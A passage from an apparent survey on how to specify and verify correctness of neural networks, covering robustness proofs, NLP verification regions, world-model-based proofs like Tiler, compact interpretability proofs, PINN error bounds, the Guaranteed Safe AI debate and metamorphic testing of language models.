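Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that Huan Zhang and others had published in 2019 with robustness proofs for ε = 0.4. For 87 percent of the test images, the proofs guarantee that the network gives the original label to every image in the ball. On the 100 automatically altered images, the network kept the original label 96 percent of the time, but its label matched people's on only 63 percent (60 in the paper's introduction). On the hand-altered images, its label matched people's on 12 percent, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. People had kept the original label for 63 percent of the first set and 12 percent of the second, so a network that nearly always keeps it would be expected to match them about that often. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proofs are mathematically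 correct.

The 88 percent comes from alterations that a person chose in order to change the digit, so it does not measure how much of the ball has a different label. Random noise of the same size may leave the digit unchanged. In one of the paper's photo examples, a deliberate change replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise at the same distance is imperceptible. But a proof that the output is true has to hold for every input in the region, so one image whose correct label has changed is enough to refute it.

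Networks built for robustness did worse on these images than an ordinary one. Among the automatically altered images at ε = 0.4 that people had relabelled, a network with no defence gave the new label 51 percent of the time, while a robust design called Binary-ABS gave it 8 percent of the time. The usual robustness score hides this weakness because it counts the original label as correct for every altered image, even one that now shows a different digit.

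Tramèr and colleagues also construct a small mathematical example in which the two scores are as far apart as possible. An input has a feature x1, equal to 1/2 or −1/2, whose sign is the true class. A second feature, x2, equals 1 or −1, and its sign nearly always matches the class in the available data. A classifier that uses only x2 keeps its high score even if an adversary may shift every feature by 0.99, since that is too little to flip the sign of x2. But a shift of slightly more than 1/2 flips the sign of x1, which changes the true class. The adversary can make this classifier wrong on every input.

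Later work by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tries to separate the images in a ball that keep their human label from those that lose it. They studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Changes of up to 8 are invisible, so it is reasonable to assume the label stays the same. At 16, some altered images look partly like another class, such as a frog that begins to resemble a deer. At 32, many change class. Training a network with a standard method to keep its labels at 16 instead of 8 lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 81 to 65 percent. Addepalli and colleagues attribute such losses to training the network to answer "frog" for images that look like deer.

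To fix this, they train on the two parts of the ball separately. Human labels for every altered image would cost too much, so they use the network's own predictions in place of human judgment on the images that change class. This improved training, but the predictions could not justify assuming that the correct label is constant across the ball in a proof about the same network, because any mistake the network made would also enter the specification.

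The competition's rules leave it to whoever proposes a problem to judge whether the correct answer is the same throughout the region. In 2026 the organisers began checking, with no tolerance, that a submitted counterexample lies inside the specified region, because enlarging the region even slightly can make a true property false. For a robustness problem, a counterexample inside the region is valid if the network gives it a different label, even if a person would agree with the new label.

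### One digit in a sentence

A small change to a factual statement can reverse its truth. Changing one digit of the true statement "7919 is prime" gives "7917 is prime", which is false because 7917 = 3 × 2639. The only prime from 7910 to 7919 is 7919. If a system correctly answers "yes" to "Is 7919 prime?" and is robust to changes in the last digit, it gives the wrong answer for the other nine numbers.

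The assumption that the correct answer stays constant fails even sooner for sums, because the answer to 12 + 15 changes whenever one number changes and the other stays the same. If a proof showed that a system answers 27 for every whole first number from 11 to 13, with the second number fixed at 15, it would show that the system gets 11 + 15 and 13 + 15 wrong.

The mayors are a more favourable case. If an archive shows that Jones held office in a town from 1 January 1950 to 31 December 1953, the correct answer is constant over 1,461 dates. Proving that the system answers "Jones" on all of them then proves that all 1,461 answers are true. But the archive record that justifies treating the answer as constant is itself the relevant part of T, so proving robustness saves no historical research. Whether the correct answer stays constant also depends on which part of the question changes. A different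 date may not change the answer, but one different letter turns Boston into Bolton, another English town with its own mayors.

People can sometimes justify assuming that the correct answer is the same across an input region without knowing what it is. For example, adding a space to "Is 7919 prime?" or writing "is" in lower case doesn't change whether 7919 is prime, so all such variants share an answer. Someone who knows the answer to one variant therefore knows it for all of them.

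A robustness proof shows that every output in a region is true if the correct answer at one point, the anchor, is known independently and a separate argument shows that the correct answer is the same throughout the region. Under these conditions, a counterexample is a definite error. Without the argument for constancy, the proof shows only that the output is stable, and a supposed counterexample may be a correct answer to a question that has changed. In both cases, the proof covers only the neighbourhoods of anchors, and questions about towns that no historian has studied have no anchor.

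### Regions made of sentences

Verifying a language system requires a region of text, and researchers have mainly used two kinds. One contains all the sentences made by replacing words in an original sentence with synonyms. *S-GBT* (2026) gives a typical definition. Language networks represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the word's position in a space with many dimensions. A word's synonym set contains its k nearest neighbours within some distance in this space. The region contains every sentence in which each word is either the original or a member of its synonym set, and the property to be proved is that the network gives all of these sentences the original sentence's correct label.

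If each word in a twenty-word sentence has eight alternatives, the sentence has 9^20 variants, or about 10^19. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes checking such variants one by one as computationally infeasible.

The definition treats words with nearby embeddings as synonyms. If the embeddings of 7919 and 7917 are close enough, the region around "7919 is prime", which is true, also contains "7917 is prime", which is false. Many of these classifiers detect sentiment, which rarely changes when one number is swapped for another.

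The other kind of region is a ball in embedding space. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) take a sentence and let the embedding of one word move up to a distance ε in any direction. The verifier has to show that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, gives the sentence the same label throughout the ball. That label is the one the network gave the original sentence, so without a human label to compare it with, the proof may show that the network is consistently wrong.

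Because a vocabulary is finite and a ball contains infinitely many points, most of the points lie between words and correspond to no sentence, so T does not apply to them. A successful proof still covers any real sentences inside the ball. If the proof fails, the counterexample may be a point that no user could type.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between points and sentences the embedding gap and measured its effects. Their small classifiers, like those in the safeNLP benchmark, take a whole sentence as a single point. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The researchers drew regions around 3,400 such questions and used the ERAN verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout each region. They also used a program to generate 144,500 rewordings of the questions,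 with changes such as misspellings and swapped words, and counted how many fell inside the regions.

| Region | Share of regions proved | Share of rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes around each question, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cubes around each question, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Boxes around each question and some rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| One box around nearly all the questions | 0% | 50.91% |

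The smallest cubes have a high proof rate but contain almost no other sentences. On a second set of questions, which asked for medical advice, the verifier proved 97.86 percent of the smallest cubes, but these contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings.

Boxes drawn around actual rewordings were a better compromise, because they fit the sentences more closely than the larger cubes while having about the same volume. With a more precise verifier and a classifier trained to resist changes within such boxes, Casadio and colleagues could prove robustness for 45 percent of the boxes. The 47.67 percent in the table counts rewordings in all the boxes, including those without a proof, so the proofs cover fewer rewordings than that. The rewordings also come from the same questions as the boxes, so it is harder to say how many new questions from real users would fall inside.

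A verified region may still contain sentences that belong to the other class. One of the original questions was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model asked to rephrase it produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, rather than whether the listener is human. If the new sentence falls inside the region, the verifier proves that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues point out that the region can then be both formally verified and demonstrably faulty.

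Casadio and colleagues asked two people to judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For 50 machine-written rephrasings of the questions about talking to a machine, the judges found the label still correct in 78 and 70 percent of cases, found it wrong in 20 and 24 percent, and were unsure about the rest. The two often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label, and Casadio and colleagues rated the judges' agreement across all 290 pairs as below satisfactory. Deciding whether the label stays constant is therefore also an oracle problem. An automatic filter that removed rephrasings whose embeddings were far from the original's accepted a much larger share than the judges did, and it relied on the same embeddings whose accuracy was in doubt.

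Whether a change is harmless also depends on the property. One of the programmed changes adds "not", as in "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" The question is still about being a chatbot, so its correct label stays the same. But adding "not" to "7919 is prime" makes a true statement false. Casadio and colleagues left this change out for the medical questions because turning "pain" into "no pain" made the labels ambiguous. A region carefully checked for a topic classifier can therefore be useless for checking truth.

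### How large the verified language networks are

Casadio and colleagues also surveyed earlier proofs about language networks. The proofs that hold with certainty covered networks with roughly 100,000 to a million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Casadio and colleagues' own classifiers had about 10,000. The regions were word substitutions, deletions, misspellings or small balls around embeddings, and the outputs were usually class labels such as "positive review".

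Progress since then has been gradual. Liu, Zhang and Zhao verified transformers with up to six layers, and the four-layer TinyBERT, on 1,400 problems about the sentiment of reviews, with only one word allowed to vary in each. Their tighter bounds sometimes proved robustness within a ball 3.6 times the radius that the best earlier method could manage. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) also reports that these proof methods apply only to small networks so far. It predicts that they will be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters, but lists a complete formal account of robustness for text as an open problem.

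Randomised smoothing already works on larger models, but its guarantee is weaker. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote, without analysing the network's internal calculations. If the majority is large enough, the vote is statistically likely to be the same for any input within a certain distance. The largest model in the survey by Casadio and colleagues had about a billion parameters, and each certificate used 5,000 random samples and allowed a 5 percent chance of error. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the original model.

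*CluCERT* (2025) adapts this method to large language models and tries to reduce the computation needed to run them so many times. It chooses synonyms using embeddings and WordNet, a database of word meanings. People compiled WordNet by meaning, so it gives some independent support for assuming that the correct answer stays constant. But even a perfect dictionary wouldn't show whether replacing one number, name or date with another keeps a statement true.

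## Correctness proofs in which a model of the world supplies the truth

A robustness proof takes the correct answer at one input and extends it to neighbouring inputs. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) instead derives the correct answer from a mathematical description of the situations that produce the inputs. It then proves that the network's output is close to the correct answer for every input the described situations can produce. Yang and Rinard present this as the first proof of its kind.

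In the paper's example, a camera photographs a straight road, and a neural network estimates the camera's distance from the centreline and its viewing angle from each image. Finding these two numbers from the pixels is difficult, which is why a network is used. But a short program can use ordinary geometry to calculate the image from the camera's position and angle. Because the program starts with these two numbers, the correct answer is known for every image it generates.

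### States, observations and tiles

Yang and Rinard's specification has three parts. The state space S is the set of all situations under consideration, where each state s is an offset from the centreline and an angle. The observation process g maps a state to the set of inputs that state could produce. The ground truth function λ maps a state to the correct answer, which here is the offset and angle. An input is feasible if at least one state in S can produce it, and the feasible inputs make up the region R.

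This defines a truth function without anyone labeling images. The possible correct answers for an image x are the values λ(s) for all states s that could have produced x. T(x, y) is 1 if y is within a chosen tolerance of all of them. If two camera positions produce the same image, the output has to be within that tolerance of the correct values for both positions.

S contains infinitely many states, so Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, works on pieces of it. For a single number such as the offset, Tiler has five steps.

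1. Divide S into small cells that together cover it. The images that a cell can produce form a tile of the input region.
2. For each cell, find a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the correct answer.
3. Draw a box around the tile, in a shape that the verifier can handle.
4. Use the verifier to find bounds l′ and u′ on the network's output over the whole box.
5. Compute the cell's error bound, e = max(u′ − l, u − l′). The largest e of any cell limits the error on every feasible input.

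Suppose one cell holds the offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, so l = 10.0 and u = 10.1. As the camera moves within the cell, the points on the road that each pixel captures shift slightly. One pixel might capture points between 2.2 and 2.4 units from the middle of the centreline, where the paint fades into the road surface. If brightness falls evenly from 0.7 at 1 unit to 0.3 at 3 units, that pixel's brightness lies between 0.42 and 0.46. The box consists of one such range for every pixel. Suppose the verifier finds that the network's output over this box lies between l′ = 9.7 and u′ = 10.6. The worst possible overestimate is 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6 and the worst possible underestimate is 10.1 − 9.7 = 0.4, so e = 0.6.

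A small e proves that the network is accurate, but a large e doesn't prove that it is inaccurate, because the actual worst error in the cell may be smaller than e. The formula compares the two ranges as wholes instead of matching each output with its own state, so it would give e = 0.1 even for a perfect network, whose outputs would run from 10.0 to 10.1. The box also lets every pixel vary independently, so it contains images that no camera position produces, and the network may do badly on those.

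### Fifteen hours for two variables

In the case study, the offset ranges from −40 to 40 units, with a unit of about 5 centimetres, and the angle from −60° to 60°. The images are 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. The small network has two convolutional layers (which look for local patterns in an image), a layer of 100 units and two outputs. Cells of 0.1 units by 0.1° give 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles. Each tile needs four optimisation problems to find the highest and lowest outputs for the offset and the angle. Solving them all took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly half a second of processor time per problem.

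| Quantity | Range | Guaranteed error at most | Largest error observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 80 units | 12.66 units | 9.12 units |
| Angle | 120° | 7.13° | 4.08° |

Yang and Rinard found the observed errors by sampling several camera positions in each cell, so the true worst offset error lies between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or about 46 and 63 centimetres. Most of the large bounds come from places where the network actually makes large errors. For 99 percent of the state space, the guaranteed offset error is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres.

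Smaller cells tighten the bounds, but halving both sides of a cell quadruples the number of tiles. Larger cells don't necessarily save time, because each problem gets harder to solve. Above a cell size of 0.2, the total solving time went up.

The number of state variables matters far more. Adding a third variable, such as the camera's height, and dividing it into 1,000 cells would produce 960 million tiles and 3.84 billion optimisation problems. If each problem still took half a second, the same 40 processors would need 15,000 hours, or about 20 months. A fourth variable with 1,000 cells would take about 1,700 years. Because the tiles are independent, 40,000 processors could finish the three-variable case in 15 hours. But rain, worn paint, shadows and other cars would each add more variables. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for problems with few state variables and an observation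 process that someone can model precisely.

The guarantee also covers only the modelled world, which contains a flat road, three painted lines and a black sky. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to tell whether a given image is feasible, but a program can easily check whether it falls inside one of the boxes. If it does, the network's output is close to a correct output for some similar, feasible image. A photograph with a shadow across the road may fall outside every box, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it.

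Tiler would not help with the mayor questions, even with unlimited computing power. An image of the road contains information about where the camera was, but the question "Who was mayor of town t on date d?" would be the same whoever held the office. If S includes every possible history, every name is a possible correct answer, and no single output matches them all. If S includes only the actual history, there is one correct answer, but describing that history means filling in the table of mayors.

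### Learned descriptions of roads

Yang and Rinard could write g by hand because their road was so simple. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained a network called a decoder to do the job of g. They collected 10,000 images from a driving simulator, each labelled with the car's distance from a lane marker and its angle to the marker. The decoder learned from these to generate the 16 × 16 image for a given distance and angle.

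They then connected the decoder to the network they wanted to check, which estimates the distance from an image. The combined network takes in a distance and an angle, and should return the same distance. If G is the decoder and P is the network under test, the property is

|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres, for every distance d and angle θ in a cell.

The verifier searches over two numbers instead of 256 pixels. The property also compares each output with its own d and includes only images that the decoder can generate, so it avoids both causes of Tiler's loose bounds.

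Of 400 cells, the verifier proved the property in 218 (55 percent), found counterexamples in 56 (14 percent) and reached no verdict in 126 (32 percent). This took 208 hours, with up to five cells checked at a time. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can see which car positions cause errors without looking through images.

Serrano and colleagues describe this as correctness "modulo the learned decoder". The correct distance is known because it is one of the decoder's inputs, but the decoder may not draw what a camera would see from that position. Its images scored 0.823 against the originals on a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical. If the decoder always drew the marker slightly too far to the left, a network that reads real images correctly could fail, and a network with a matching error could pass. Matching errors are a real possibility because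 Serrano and colleagues trained the decoder and the network being checked on the same images.

In a second experiment, some of the training images had unlabelled gaps in the painted line. The decoder learned an extra variable that controls the gap. This let the verifier cover a kind of damage that nobody had defined mathematically, but only as the decoder had learned to draw it. With the tolerance doubled to 0.5, the verifier verified 37 percent of the cells and found counterexamples in 36 percent.

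Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, use a learned network to define the input region. They wanted to prove that a driving network developed by Audi never outputs a suggestion to steer far left when the road bends right. Because nobody can write "the road bends right" as constraints on millions of pixels, people label example images, and a small classifier is trained to recognise such bends from the values in the Audi network's last few layers. The verifier then searches for values at which the classifier detects a right-hand bend and the driving network outputs a suggestion to steer far left.

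It found none, but the proof assumes that the values in those layers stay within the ranges that occurred in the training data, which a monitor can check while the car is driving. The proof also assumes that the classifier is right about every possible image, which no monitor can check. If the classifier misses right-hand bends with probability γ, Cheng and colleagues claim a guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network also behaves safely on any training images that the classifier misses.

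Even with a perfect classifier, the proof would still allow many errors. A correct network never steers far to the left on such roads, so the check is complete, but it is not sound, because a network that drives straight ahead also passes. Cheng and colleagues could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight ahead, and they suspect the network itself was the reason. For some other properties, such as traffic in neighbouring lanes, the classifier was hardly better than chance, possibly because the last layers of a network that only chooses a path no longer contain that information.

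### The largest of four numbers

Some questions have answers that don't depend on the state of the world, so their specifications need no world model. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. T is trivial to write, and the region contains 64^4 (about 16.8 million) sequences. They wanted to prove a lower bound on each transformer's accuracy with far less computation than running it on every sequence would take.

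They first studied how one of the networks works inside, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each part of the input influences the output. This network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, then copies the number that gets the most. Measurements on the other 150 networks matched this description.

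Gross and colleagues then used the description to write shorter proofs. One of them checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 5, 9, 2, 7, for example, it checks sequences that end in 7, include at least one 9, and contain only 5s, 7s and 9s or only 2s, 7s and 9s. They prove that if the network gets all of these right, it also gets 5, 9, 2, 7 right. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

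| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| With simple approximations | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique that tightens sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The middle two proofs take much less computation, but they prove less. A bound of 95.31 percent leaves nearly 790,000 sequences without a guarantee, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. Gross and colleagues expect this gap to be a serious obstacle for larger models. Each part of a network contains small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one attempt, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless.

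A follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), applies the method to networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Its explanation of these networks gives tighter bounds from shorter proofs than earlier explanations do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of how a network works. All of this research reduces the work needed to cover a region, but it takes T as given, so it doesn't make T any easier to specify in the mayors example.

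### Networks that solve differential equations

A differential equation can specify the right answer even when nobody has calculated it. For example, the equation u′(t) = −u(t), with u(0) = 1, means that a quantity u starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its current size. Suppose a network outputs a function v as the solution. Anyone can compute the residual, r(t) = v′(t) + v(t), without knowing the true solution. If v(0) = 1 and the residual is zero at all times, v is the solution.

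Physics-informed neural networks learn by reducing the residual at a finite number of points. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) cite one for the spread of pollutants in groundwater that, once trained, takes 2.7 milliseconds per point, compared with about a minute for a conventional solver. But when they sampled this network's squared residual at random points, the largest value was 0.0011 with 10,000 points and 21.09 with a million, because the smaller sample had missed a region where the network fails badly.

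∂-CROWN computes an upper limit on the residual at every point in a continuous range of times and places. It extends a standard verification technique, which encloses the network's output between two linear functions, to enclose the output's derivatives too. It then repeatedly splits the part of the domain where the limit is furthest above the sampled values. For the groundwater network, it proved that the squared residual never exceeds 21.34, just above the largest sampled value. The calculation took about 28 days on a laptop. For Burgers' equation, which describes simple fluid flow and traffic, the limit was 0.103 and the largest sampled value was 0.018.

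These limits apply to the residual and not to the distance from the true solution, as Eiras and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, if v starts at exactly 1 and its residual never exceeds ρ in size, its error never exceeds ρ either, because the equation damps errors as they arise. For u′(t) = u(t), errors grow instead, and the corresponding limit is ρ(e^t − 1), or about 22,000ρ at t = 10, so a small residual can go with a large error. Conversely, a function with tiny, rapid ripples can be very close to the solution and still have a large residual.

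Researchers have derived limits on the solution error for particular kinds of differential equation. *Certified machine learning* (2022) does so for linear partial differential equations, which involve several variables such as time and position. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) covers most linear differential equations in one variable and some nonlinear ones.

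Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, give a more general recipe. If the equation has exactly one solution, and a known constant C limits how far a residual can push an answer from that solution, then

solution error ≤ C × (largest residual anywhere in the domain).

A verifier supplies the residual limit, and a mathematician derives C for the equation. For Poisson's equation on a square, this proved that the error was at most 0.0040, and the actual error was 0.0018. The limits were much looser for the Van der Pol equation, which describes a type of oscillator. The larger of two limits was about 54 times the measured error at the mildest setting and about 190 times at the most extreme.

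*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) computes a separate error interval for each point. For most of the paper's equations, this interval is for the error relative to a conventional numerical solution on a grid, which is also an approximation. For one class of one-dimensional equations, the paper gives a fully computable bound on the error relative to the true solution.

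When such a limit is small enough for the application, a pass proves that the network's answer matches the equation's solution to within the tolerance everywhere in the domain. Hydrologists still have to determine whether the groundwater under a particular field follows the equation, because a proof about the network can't show that.

### Whether a world model can cover enough of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of proof to advanced AI systems in general. Their programme combines a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. They name truthfulness as one possible specification, though their main concern is harm. The model must include every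 future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 has no world model. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, and the decoder in "Generate and Verify" comes close to this. At Level 3, experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities. At Level 4, someone has proved that the model agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world, as it does for finding the largest of four numbers.

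Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate models of the systems that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares one proposal about biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A proof that a molecule is harmless would have to cover its effects on all human RNA, and biologists do not yet know what much of that RNA does. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety work.

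Even with an accurate theory, someone has to measure the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that predicting whether a molecule is toxic requires facts about human cells, even with a perfect theory of physics. A proof about a design also doesn't show that the deployed system matches the design. Verified software can run on a faulty chip, and a customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't confirm that the company is running the version described in the proof.

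Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one in 1,000 chance of error at each step, the guaranteed probability of safety after 1,000 steps is about 37 percent. Raising it to 99 percent requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step, and someone has to justify that rate with evidence from outside the model.

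Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This does not seem to follow, because an AI that pursues a plan has to predict the consequences of that plan, while a verifier has to cover every output the system might produce. The AI's knowledge may also take a form that no human can audit. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

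They handle people by modelling a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is sound if the set includes what people really do. But a wider set makes fewer properties provable, just as including every possible history made it impossible to prove any answer about a mayor.

A more general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because engineers can inspect and challenge explicit assumptions. But those assumptions can still be false, and a test on a real road can expose a mistake that every proof based on the model would share.

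Supporters of formal methods argue that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, rather than verify whatever they already have, and restrict them to settings with good models, as aircraft engineers already do for some controllers. AI systems have become much better at finding formal proofs since 2024. This helps with the verifier and may make larger models practical, but a proof still can't show that its world model matches the world.

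A general-purpose chatbot is difficult to restrict in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm may depend on many different facts about the user's situation. As an alternative, they mention requiring that a system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This wouldn't require modeling the advice's consequences, but someone would need to find out what the system believes, as with honesty.

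## Experiments that find errors by comparing answers to related questions

A metamorphic relation requires less knowledge than a world model, which has to supply the correct answer for every input. The relation only describes how the correct answers to two or more inputs must be related.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) explains the procedure with a program that finds the shortest path between two points on a map. On a large map, nobody can confirm an answer by listing every path, because the number of paths grows exponentially. The tester instead takes a source input, such as "from a to b", and swaps the two points to get a follow-up input, "from b to a". If every road runs both ways, the two shortest paths must have the same length, so a program that returns 40 kilometres in one direction and 43 in the other has a fault.

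The same steps work for a language model. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o is given a text saying that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. The source question asks which geological features glaciers form, and tells the model to write "unknown" if the text doesn't give the answer. The follow-up is the same input with some spaces added. GPT-4o answers "unknown" to the source question and "cirque" to the follow-up. The tool reports a violation because extra spaces don't change the meaning. It doesn't need the correct answer, which is "unknown" because the text covers where glaciers form and not what they form.

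### What a violation proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write a relation as an implication. If questions x1 and x2 satisfy a condition P, then their correct answers y1 and y2 satisfy a condition Q. If a model's answers to such questions violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Comparing answers to more related questions can raise the minimum number of errors we can be sure of. If a system answers "Smith" to six wordings of a question about who is mayor and "Jones" to four others, at least four of the ten answers are wrong, and all ten may be. If two numerical answers should be equal but differ by d, at least one is off by d/2 or more.

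These conclusions require a valid relation. Chen and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the function that the program is supposed to compute. Path lengths need not be equal on a map with one-way streets, so a difference there may not indicate an error. An equality relation also assumes that each question has only one correct answer. A system that answers two wordings of "Name a prime number above 100" with 101 and 103 is right both times.

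### How much of a full oracle the relations recover

In ordinary software, a few varied relations can find nearly as many faulty programs as a full oracle. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) gave computer science students three hours of training and asked them to find relations for five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, which did tasks such as multiplying matrices and packing several knapsacks. The students found 99 valid relations. They also proposed a few invalid ones, which a trainer could usually spot in less than a minute.

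A tool then produced 4,733 faulty versions of the programs, each with one small error such as a wrong arithmetic operator. The researchers compared the relations with two other tests. One noticed only crashes, while the other was a full oracle that compared every output with the original program's. They scored the relations as

(faults found by relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found by the oracle − faults found by crashes).

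A score of 0 means that the relations did no better than waiting for crashes, and 1 means that they did as well as the oracle. Using all of a program's relations gave scores from 0.96 to 1.18. Scores could exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs sometimes triggered faults that the oracle's random inputs missed. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations were enough for a score of 0.9. Of the 99 individual relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 and 14 scored below 0.1. Relations that experienced testers considered dissimilar found more faults than relations chosen at random.

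The relations also revealed three real faults in two of the programs before anyone had added artificial ones. Chen and colleagues report similar successes in heavily used software, including more than 100 faults that one simple relation helped find in two popular C compilers.

However, the score counts faulty programs, not wrong outputs. A faulty version counts as found if a single relation fails once in about a thousand runs. With a language model, a tester already knows that some answers are wrong and wants to know which ones. A language model's faults may also be harder to expose. A wrong arithmetic operator often disrupts the pattern that a relation describes, but a model that has learned the wrong name for a city's mayor can give that name however someone words the question.

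### Half a million tests on language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind on language models, reported in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined suitable relations, and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. The most common type requires the output to stay the same after a change to the input that should preserve its meaning, such as a paraphrase. Others require the output to change after an edit such as adding "not".

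They implemented 36 of the relations and tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, an open model. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. This gave 561,267 tests, each comparing a source output with one or more follow-up outputs.

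On average, 18 percent of the tests reported a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14 percent, and Hermes 2 had the highest at 21 percent. The rates for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 percent. The highest rate came from swapping two entities with an asymmetrical relation, which should reverse the answer, for example from "parent" to "child". Two relations about chains of implication almost never failed, but they required only that the model not call certain pairs of sentences contradictory.

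The source questions came from datasets with answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could compare the two kinds of oracle. In the table, a source answer is "right" if it matches the key.

| Task | No violation, source right | No violation, source wrong | Violation, source right | Violation, source wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 67% | 21% | 9% | 3% |
| Whether a sentence follows | 59% | 23% | 13% | 6% |
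| Sentiment | 59% | 13% | 22% | 5% |
| Relation between two entities | 9% | 57% | 4% | 30% |
| All tests | about 53% | about 27% | about 11% | about 10% |

For questions about a passage, the source answer was wrong in 24 percent of tests, but only 3 percent of tests had both a wrong source answer and a violation. A single comparison therefore flagged about one in eight wrong source answers. The figures for relations between entities are less reliable because that dataset lists several correct relations for a text, and the researchers randomly chose one as the key. Many of the answers marked wrong may therefore be right.

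In about 11 percent of all tests, the relation failed even though the source answer matched the key. Cho and colleagues count these as faults that labelled tests miss, because the key covers only the source question and the error is probably in the follow-up answer. But some of these violations are false alarms, so 11 percent overestimates the rate of real faults.

Three of the researchers divided up 967 violations and inspected them by hand to find out how common false alarms are. They judged 62 percent to be real faults and 38 percent to be false alarms. The paper's introduction gives a count of 937 and a rounded figure of 60 percent, confusingly labeled "true positive (FP) rate", but the results section makes clear that the figure refers to real faults. The sample took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare violations carried as much weight as common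 ones. Multiplying 18 percent by 62 percent would therefore not give the overall rate of real faults.

### Why rewordings misfire

False alarms are rare when a relation is exact. For example, negating a number never changes its square, and a program can negate numbers perfectly. With text, a person or program has to paraphrase the question and then judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, and either step can go wrong.

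The most common cause of false alarms was the transformation of the question. One relation adds spelling mistakes that shouldn't change the answer, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. If a question becomes unintelligible, a different answer isn't necessarily a factual error. Synonyms can also change the correct answer. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" is harmless in a question about buildings, but changing "the movie was great" to "the movie was superb" may justifiably raise a sentiment score. In the mayor example, "Who ran the town?" looks like a paraphrase of "Who was mayor?", but in some towns an appointed manager runs the administration.

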